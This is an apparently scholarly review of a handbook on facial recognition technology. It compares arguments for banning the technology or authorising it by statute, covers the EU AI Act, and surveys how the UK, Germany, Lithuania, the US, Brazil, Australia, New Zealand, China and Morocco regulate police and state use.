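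De Hert and Bouchagiar credit "the EU" with this joint work, but neither of the two regulators that investigated together was in the EU by then. A tribunal set aside the British fine in October 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling two years later. The case supports cooperation between regulators, though it also shows how long a company can resist them.

In Illinois, the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the state's biometric privacy statute, and the company settled in May 2022 without admitting liability. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from selling its database to most private businesses nationwide. De Hert and Bouchagiar call this an almost universal ban, but that description does not fit police use, because Illinois forces lose access for five years and forces in other states keep it. Clearview also did not have to delete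 what it had already collected.

### Permission by statute

Lynch and Campbell object to treating all uses of FRT alike, as a total ban would. A traveller at a passport gate knows what is happening and gets something in return, while someone whom cameras track across a city may not know about it. Other uses, such as searching lawfully obtained footage for a suspect, fall between these. Lynch and Campbell ask who runs the system and why, whether the person consented, whether anyone independent approved it, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion.

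Lynch and Campbell argue that the state should use FRT only where a statute explicitly authorises it and after an ethical review. A code of practice would fill in the detail, and someone independent would approve and oversee each operation to ensure it was necessary and proportionate. They do not trust police to restrain themselves for long. New Zealand's police have paused any consideration of live FRT and Scotland's agreed to hold off, but Lynch and Campbell suspect that public opinion influenced these decisions as much as principle did. A force can also drop its own policy at any time.

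They also want a strong regulator, and cite the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner as a good example. The commissioner has issued a code of practice for police use of biometric data, reviews law and practice, and tells the public how to challenge the police. They do not list approving operations in advance among the commissioner's functions, so the independent approval they ask for would have to come from someone else. Police Scotland was not using live FRT when they wrote, so the model had not yet been tested on the use that worries people most.

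Kuhlmann reaches a similar conclusion from EU fundamental rights law. Privacy and data protection are not absolute rights, so a state may limit them if the interference is strictly necessary and a specific law sets out who may use FRT, for what purpose, and how long they may keep the data. The EU's Court of Justice has been lenient about whether a measure works: it accepted fingerprints in passports, and the automated screening of air passengers, despite considerable error rates. On Kuhlmann's reading, inaccuracy alone is unlikely to make FRT unlawful, and the stricter limits come from another line of cases.

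Those cases concern laws that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's calls and locations in case police needed them later. The court rejected such general retention even for fighting serious crime, because it covers people with no connection to any offence. It allows retention that is limited in time and targeted at certain people or places, such as airports, stations and areas with much serious crime. Kuhlmann reasons that a face is at least as sensitive as a phone record, and that cameras in a square also capture everyone who passes. On this reasoning, a state may not build a database of the faces of people who have given it no reason to, and may use live FRT only in limited areas and against serious crime or comparable threats.

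The analogy is strongest for databases. It is weaker for live cameras that immediately delete faces that don't match, because the state then keeps nothing. Kuhlmann admits that deletion makes the interference less severe but thinks the limits probably still apply. Street cameras cannot single out a category of person, so the limits have to be mostly geographic, yet the permitted places include stations, which nearly everybody uses. Kuhlmann also describes the case law on national security as slightly stricter than it is. Since 2020 the court has allowed general retention for a limited time when there is a serious and genuine threat. By the same analogy, a government might justify cameras across a whole city during a terrorist alert.

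### Particular uses or the capability itself

In a country with no statute on FRT, this disagreement makes little difference for now. Lynch and Campbell's rule would require police to stop using it until the legislature acts, and Zalnieriute's suspension would do much the same. The Australian Human Rights Commission has recommended a moratorium followed by a law, and both chapters cite that recommendation in support.

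They disagree about what the law could later allow. Lynch and Campbell, like Kuhlmann, think the harm depends on how the technology is used, so a good statute can remove most of it. On Zalnieriute's argument, the harm begins before any use, because a protester who sees a camera cannot tell whose faces are on the watchlist or whether the rules will hold next year, and may reasonably fear the capability whatever the statute says. Moscow's World Cup cameras were later used to identify anti-war protesters, which supports her argument. But Moscow is weak evidence about places where courts can stop the police, and Lynch and Campbell's proposal is meant to create such controls.

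Retrospective FRT complicates both the case for a ban and the case for permission by statute. After the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, police ran the software over their own videos, private recordings, media images and railway station footage to identify offenders. A ban on live FRT would not have prevented this, and protesters who fear being identified next week lose much the same anonymity as those who fear being identified today. If Zalnieriute's reasoning is right, it therefore also calls for limits on searching recordings of protests, though she does not spell this out. Kuhlmann regards a search for a known offender's face as a fairly minor interference because the suspect's own conduct prompted it. That is reasonable as long as police search only for suspects. A statute would have to impose that limit and specify which offences at a protest justify a search, or blocking a road could be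 enough.

### Accuracy and discrimination

More accurate software would lead to fewer wrongful stops and, if developers also closed the accuracy gaps between groups, fewer wrongful stops of minorities, but it would not protect anonymity. In a remark that appears on the Algorithmic Justice League's *Facial recognition technology*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog calls FRT harmful when inaccurate and "incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets".

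It might not end discrimination either. Marcus Smith and Monique Mann, who wrote the handbook's chapter on the subject, trace bias to both the software's training data and the society in which police use it, as Matulionyte and Zalnieriute summarise. Even with a flawless system, police will pursue minorities more often if they put more of them on watchlists or place cameras in minority neighbourhoods. Smith and Mann nevertheless oppose a general ban, which they think is unrealistic and would not cure discriminatory policing. They are right on the second point, but they do not really address the possibility that a ban could stop the technology from making matters worse while slower reforms go on.

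### What privacy law can reach

Zalnieriute cites Jake Goldenfein's chapter, *Privacy's Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* (2024), for the view that privacy law has severe limits in regulating police facial recognition. But Goldenfein finds those limits further up the supply chain, with the companies and universities that gather the photographs, and says privacy law has dealt effectively with police watchlists.

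Goldenfein criticises the law for treating a photograph as a representation, a picture for people to look at. Online photographs are now mostly "operational", meaning that machines collect them, extract measurements and pass these to other machines, and no human needs to view them. EU law counts a photograph as biometric data only after specific technical processing, although any clear picture of a face already contains the information the software needs.

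French and Australian regulators both ruled against Clearview, but for different reasons. France's regulator treated the company's images as personal data but, on Goldenfein's reading, not as specially protected biometric data. It ruled against Clearview because people who post pictures do not reasonably expect them to end up in a police search engine. Australia's regulator held that the biometric templates were sensitive. Goldenfein calls reasonable expectation a flimsy basis, a criticism with some merit, since people may come to expect their pictures to be used this way. Collections of unnamed faces mostly escape scrutiny. One, called Brainwash, came from a café webcam that recorded customers queuing, providing the unposed images that surveillance software needs.

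Privacy law has had some success in protecting protesters from facial recognition. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to private life and free expression by using the technology to identify, locate and arrest him. Gabrielli notes that this was the first such ruling by an international court and that critics thought it too modest. It also came almost four years after the arrest, when Russia had already left the European Convention on Human Rights. The best argument for putting a clear rule in a statute is that people have to decide whether to attend a protest before a court can rule on how it was surveilled.

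### What the EU chose

The AI Act contains such a rule. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, unless the use is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
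- finding or identifying a suspect in one of sixteen kinds of serious offence, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights and get prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision binds them. In an emergency they may start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if it is refused. Police can use these powers only if their member state has passed a law allowing it, and a state may allow less than the Act does or nothing at all.

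Although framed as a ban, this most resembles Kuhlmann's position, since it requires a national legal basis, strict necessity and a restriction to serious crime. It is not the ban Zalnieriute wants. The requirement for prior authorisation is close to what Lynch and Campbell propose. De Hert and Bouchagiar get one precise prohibition of the kind they asked for, on building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage. That prohibition fits Clearview closely, but Goldenfein expects it to leave the trade in training photographs almost untouched.

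The EU's AI Act makes no special exception for protests. Police in a member state with the necessary law could ask a judge for permission to look for a murder suspect at a march, and the cameras would also scan everyone else there. Police could not scan the crowd for shoplifters. The Act's ban on live identification does not cover searches of recorded footage, which are subject to looser rules, so police who may not identify marchers live may still be able to search the recording for a suspect.

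## How the countries in the handbook regulate government use

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to national law, and outside the EU only national law applies. The handbook's country chapters describe that law as it stood in about 2022 and 2023. In most of these countries, police began using FRT under rules written for other purposes.

| Country | What police rely on | Whom the rules bind | Main gap |
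|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Common-law powers, data protection law, codes and police policies | Police; companies through data protection law | No statute on watchlists or locations |
| Germany | General police and data protection laws; one specific law in Saxony | Public authorities | General laws are too vague for FRT |
| Lithuania | A general power to process data that police need | Public authorities, at least on paper | Police practice has outrun the rules |
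| United States | General powers, with state and city limits | Depends on the place | Patchy rules that are easy to reverse |
| Brazil | No specific law | Mostly bodies other than police | The promised law on policing is missing |
| Australia and New Zealand | Privacy law and police policies | Agencies and companies | No FRT statute and little redress |
| China | Broad public security exceptions | Mainly companies | Few limits on the state |
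| Morocco | The security services' general authority | Few limits on security bodies | Almost no public oversight |

### Police discretion and the courts: the United Kingdom

British police have used live FRT for years, though no statute mentions it. They rely on the broad powers to keep the peace and prevent crime that judges have long recognised under the common law. In *Bridges v South Wales Police*, the first case in the world on the legality of police facial recognition, the courts considered whether those powers were a sufficient legal basis for its use.

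Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, argued that police cameras had captured his face twice, in a busy shopping area in December 2017 and at the arms fair protest in March 2018. With support from the campaign group Liberty, he challenged both deployments and the system in general. Its watchlists included people wanted on warrants and escaped prisoners, but also people of "possible interest" for intelligence purposes.

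Everyone in the case agreed that the scanning interfered with private life, which Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Any interference must be in accordance with the law, pursue a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and be proportionate. In 2019 the High Court found that the police met all three conditions. It considered the cameras no more intrusive than ordinary CCTV, and thought common-law powers, existing legislation, a government code and the force's own policies provided enough of a legal framework.

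The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020 and allowed three of Bridges's five grounds. The most important was that individual officers had too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras went. The force's data protection assessment was deficient because it wrongly assumed that the system complied with Article 8. The police had also failed in their equality duty, since they had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the court did not find that it was. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought this might be understandable but held that it did not excuse the police from checking.

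Bridges lost on proportionality and on a narrower point about the force's policy document. The judges considered the effect on him negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of other people scanned. This seems lopsided, because the benefits they weighed against it came from scanning the whole crowd.

Zalnieriute criticised this part of the judgment in a separate article, *Burning Bridges* (2021). She argued that the court had underplayed the burden on protest and free expression, and that by asking only for clearer rules it had helped legitimise the spread of surveillance. The court did not require a new statute. South Wales Police did not appeal, and said the judgment would strengthen its work on operational policies.

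Nora Ni Loideain's *Lawfulness and Police Use of Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* (2024) traces some of the weakness to the European Court of Human Rights. That court once expected laws on secret surveillance to specify which offences could justify it, who could be targeted, how long it could last, and how data would be handled, shared and deleted. It has since relaxed these requirements for measures it considers less intrusive, and has sometimes treated legality and proportionality as a single question. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal concentrated on two gaps: who could be put on a watchlist and where the technology could be used. National police guidance written after the case still left forces wide discretion, and South Wales Police's own criteria allowed witnesses and possible victims on watchlists.

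Ni Loideain wants legislation, because judges consider only the issues that a particular claimant raises. One of her proposals would require police to publish their match threshold and explain any departure from the manufacturer's default. In tests of the software that the police used, lower thresholds produced more false matches for Black people than for white or Asian people.

Giulia Gentile, who wrote the handbook's other British chapter, also wants rules for companies and more openness about how police choose their suppliers. She reports a police comparison in which officers arrested 30 per cent of the people they approached after a live FRT alert, against 13.3 per cent of those they stopped and searched. The comparison makes the cameras look better than it should, because an alert points to somebody who may already be wanted, while a stop and search depends on an officer's suspicion.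 The 30 per cent figure also leaves out everyone the cameras scanned without an alert.

The British government has accepted that the law needs replacing, and in December 2025 it opened a consultation on new rules. According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office called the current rules "complicated and difficult to understand" and said a member of the public would have to read four pieces of legislation, national guidance and individual forces' documents to follow them. In its consultation paper, the Home Office also defended the technology, citing 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in a year.

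Big Brother Watch welcomed the consultation in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) and complained that facial recognition had spread among police and companies without any specific legislation. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter in June listing the minimum protections they wanted.

The government had promised to respond within twelve weeks of the consultation's close in February. The Home Office published the response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), on 4 November, about six months late. The accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), promises new laws and an independent watchdog for current and future technologies. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition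 Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) says the Police Reform Bill would contain the rules for England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses. The biometrics commissioner supports the plan but wants the safeguards spelled out.

The separate code will probably not satisfy Page, who argued in *Two Cameras, Two Rules* for extending the new law to private bodies because shops and police both scan people in public places. Scotland is proceeding in a different order, as its government intends to make sure police use is lawful before any deployment (Computer Weekly, *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach*, 2026). In England and Wales, the *Bridges* problem will remain unless the bill or binding rules under it specify who may go on a watchlist and where police may put the cameras.

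### General police and data protection law: Germany and Lithuania

Andreas Engel asks whether German laws that never mention FRT can authorise its use. Germany's Constitutional Court has not ruled on the technology, so Engel reasons from its decision on automatic number-plate readers. That decision requires a concrete reason for the checks, a sufficiently important purpose, clear rules and independent supervision. A face is more personal than a number plate, so FRT should have to meet at least the same standard.

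Engel then considers three cases. At Berlin's Südkreuz station, federal police tested three FRT systems on volunteers in 2017 and 2018. In the second phase, the systems found the right person 82.8 per cent of the time on average, with a false hit rate of 0.07 per cent. Combining them raised the hit rate to 91.2 per cent and the false hit rate to 0.34 per cent. The police called the results excellent, but in a station with 100,000 passengers a day, a false hit rate of 0.34 per cent would mean about 340 false alerts a day. Engel concludes that the federal police law, which permits automatic cameras in stations, is too general to authorise permanent use on people who have not volunteered.

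The second case is the search for offenders after the 2017 G20 riots in Hamburg. The city's data protection commissioner ordered police to delete their database, which reportedly held more than 100,000 facial templates. An administrative court overturned the order. It relied on a provision that allows biometric processing when "absolutely necessary", and reasoned that officers would need years to go through the footage by eye. Engel cites the legal scholar Jan Mysegades, who objects that this reasoning is partly circular. The software was necessary because the police had collected so much footage, but the court never established what entitled them to collect all of it.

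Saxony, by contrast, has a specific law, which police have used in the border city of Görlitz. It lists the crimes it applies to, covers certain roads within 30 kilometres of the border, and requires police to delete unmatched data within 96 hours. A senior officer must order the measure and review it at least every six months. Critics find the law's description of the roads vague and would prefer a judge to give the order. The law still answers the "who" and "where" questions far better than the rules in *Bridges* did.

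When Engel wrote, Germany's governing coalition rejected biometric surveillance, but the coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to allow retrospective identification for serious crimes.

Egle Kavoliunaite-Ragauskiene finds that in Lithuania, the EU's strict rules on biometric data exist alongside police laws that allow officers to process whatever data they need. Her main example is a national register of the physical features of convicts, suspects, missing people and others. The ministerial order that governs the register mentions photographs and descriptions but not facial recognition. According to a published project description, the register acquired software for searching photographs, recognising faces on live cameras and identifying people with a phone. The project description also mentions links to three databases that the order does not list. The interior ministry did not reply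 when asked to explain.

This is some of the handbook's best investigative research, although it shows what the system can do rather than how often police use it. Few officials agreed to an interview. Two people from the private sector said law enforcement officials had told them they were comfortable with vague rules, which left the officials plenty of freedom.

Kavoliunaite-Ragauskiene also finds little public opposition, and no civil society group that makes FRT a priority. Her evidence on public opinion is thinner, because it comes from the media and several examples concern ordinary CCTV or number-plate cameras. Complaints that a security camera is too blurry, for example, do not necessarily show that people accept facial recognition.

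### Partial and local rules: the United States, Brazil, Australia and New Zealand

The American Constitution mainly protects people from the government, and it does little to protect what they reveal to others or do in public. Mailyn Fidler and Justin Hurwitz explain that police may therefore be able to get information from a company that they could not lawfully have collected themselves. Congress has passed no general law on facial recognition, so states and cities make most of the rules.

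State and local rules in the United States vary widely and change quickly. Vermont banned police use and then made an exception for cases of child sexual exploitation. Oregon forbids only the use of FRT with body cameras. Virginia had what was effectively a ban for little more than a year, then replaced it with a law that allows certain searches on reasonable suspicion if the software scores at least 98 per cent in NIST's tests. That score measures how often the software finds the right person. It does not limit false matches, and NIST has found some very large gaps in false match rates between demographic groups. By July 2022, at least sixteen localities had their own FRT rules.

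Maryland passed a law in 2024 that restricts police facial recognition searches to listed serious crimes and forbids police to rely on a match alone. Detroit, which had wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match, agreed in a settlement that year not to arrest people solely on facial recognition results. But local rules can be weak. New Orleans police received live alerts from a private camera network until 2025, although a 2022 ordinance allowed only searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. Cities also have little power over federal agents, and immigration officers began scanning faces with a phone app in 2025. Congress has so far not passed broad limits, as Fidler and Hurwitz predicted.

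Brazil's general data protection law treats facial data as sensitive but largely exempts public security and criminal investigations, which it leaves to separate legislation. Luca Belli, Walter Britto Gaspar and Nicolo Zingales found that Brazil had not passed that legislation, while a 2019 ministerial order was already making money available for facial recognition. Courts can still act against other uses. A consumer group, for instance, won an injunction against a São Paulo metro operator that used cameras to read passengers' emotions for advertising.

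The results of police facial recognition in Brazil are unclear. In the first phase of a trial in Rio de Janeiro, around Carnival in 2019, the system captured about three million facial images and found 2,465 possible matches. The trial's two phases led to 63 arrests, but the authorities published too little to judge how well the system worked. Researchers counted 151 arrests in four states from March to October that year. In the 42 cases where they knew the person's race, 90.5 per cent were black. Software errors, the make-up of the watchlists and the choice of neighbourhoods could all contribute to this figure, but it does not show how much each did.

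Lynch and Campbell found no law specific to facial recognition in Australia or New Zealand. Both countries use face matching at passport gates, and Australia uses it for access to online government services. Police and councils in Perth and Melbourne have used it in public camera networks. New Zealand's police had an outside panel to advise them on new technology. The government also had a charter on algorithms, but signing was voluntary for agencies and nobody could enforce it.

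Both countries have since changed their law. Australia's Identity Verification Services Act, passed in December 2023, authorises one-to-one checks through the federal matching system. It allows one-to-many searches in that system only to protect people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers. This is much narrower than the access Lynch and Campbell describe for police and security agencies, but the Act does not regulate cameras that state police run themselves.

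New Zealand's privacy commissioner issued a binding code on biometrics that took effect in November 2025, with a grace period until August 2026 for existing systems. Organisations must tell people that they use biometrics, show that the use is effective and proportionate, and put safeguards in place. The code applies to public agencies as well as businesses, so it is broader than the British plan. However, it does not provide the explicit statutory authorisation with independent approval that Lynch and Campbell want.

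### Limits on companies but not on the state: China

China has stricter written rules on facial data than several of the democracies in the handbook. Its Civil Code, a 2021 Supreme People's Court interpretation and the Personal Information Protection Law generally require consent, and the last of these formally covers government agencies too. But Jyh-An Lee and Peng Zhou call the system asymmetric because public security exceptions free the state from most of the limits. Companies also face civil claims for misusing data, whereas agencies mainly face administrative measures that depend on the government correcting itself.

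Guo Bing, a law professor, bought an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park, which then made face recognition a condition of entry. In *Guo Bing v. Hangzhou Safari Park*, the first court found only a breach of contract, since Guo had agreed to a photograph. In April 2021 an appeal court also held the park liable for using his facial data without consent. State television and the Supreme People's Court promoted the case as a model, but Guo was dissatisfied because the courts had not accepted that the park's use of face recognition was illegal in itself.

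In 2019, the Beijing metro announced a plan to use facial recognition to sort passengers for security checks. Lao Dongyan objected that the plan treated every passenger as a potential criminal and that the authority had held no public hearing. Her social media account was soon suspended. The metro introduced the system in some stations in 2022, but as a voluntary express lane. Lee and Zhou count this as a failure, which is perhaps slightly too bleak, since passengers could decline to use it. It is impossible to know whether Lao's criticism caused the change.

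China's national measures on facial recognition have applied since June 2025. Organisations may not make it the only way to verify someone if another method would do, and must offer an alternative to people who refuse. Those that hold the facial data of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities. Cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. These rules would have helped Guo but do much less for Lao, because public security still justifies cameras in public and the police ministry was one of the two bodies that issued the measures.

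### Security use with little oversight: Morocco

Morocco has a constitutional right to privacy, a data protection law and a regulator. But the law does not cover data collected for national defence or state security, and the regulator has shown little interest in police cameras. Sylvia Bergh and her co-authors tried to find out what happens in practice. Between March and August 2022, Francesco Colin carried out nine interviews about cities, and Issam Cherrat carried out twenty about the border. They spoke to officials, police officers, journalists, academics and activists, some of whom they found through earlier interviewees. They also studied press reports and tender documents, some of them leaked.

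This research was about as much as anyone could do safely, but it has limits. Companies refused to take part for fear of losing contracts, and no interviewee had direct knowledge of how the systems worked. Interviewees were also found through one another's contacts, so they may share the same views. The findings on cities therefore mostly concern what the authorities wanted to buy. A 389-page tender for Casablanca specified cameras that could recognise faces live and in recordings. The city had only 0.74 cameras per 1,000 people, compared with at least 8.77 in the world's ten most heavily watched cities. Many residents thought the cameras did not work.

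Foreign funding brought little scrutiny of Casablanca's early cameras. A World Bank transport loan helped pay for them even though an audit requested by the bank found them ineligible. Moroccan law also lets authorities choose a supplier directly after a tender fails, with no duty to publish the contract.

The evidence is better for the border with Ceuta and Melilla, two Spanish cities on the African coast, but it comes from Spain. The Spanish government was installing up to 35 facial recognition cameras and expected about 40,000 readings a day in Ceuta and 85,000 in Melilla. The system can compare travellers with a blacklist and detect people who enter and do not leave. Bergh and her co-authors think it probably speeds up legal crossings but does little to prevent irregular ones. Cameras cannot stop thousands of people who climb a fence together, and some migrants swim to Ceuta in fog. More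 surveillance in the north has also pushed people towards the longer and deadlier sea route to the Canary Islands.

This half of the chapter concerns European law at least as much as Moroccan law, because the cameras are Spanish and stand at Spanish posts. Campaigners complained that Spain would never treat travellers at Madrid airport this way. That is no longer quite true, because in October 2025 the EU began collecting facial images from most short-stay visitors at its external borders, including airports. EU citizens remain exempt, so their complaint about unequal treatment still has some force.

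### Whether any country now has a comprehensive framework

The editors wrote that no country had a comprehensive legal framework for state use of FRT. This is still true of the countries in the handbook, if "comprehensive" means rules that cover the main government uses and bind the police. Germany and Lithuania now have the AI Act, but it requires national legislation before police may use live identification and leaves gaps for recorded footage. China's measures are detailed but leave the state's security powers largely intact. New Zealand's code covers both public and private bodies but does not settle when police may use live cameras. England and Wales may come closest to a comprehensive framework if Parliament passes the promised law, though a bill confined to law enforcement and limited safeguarding would still leave out other government uses.
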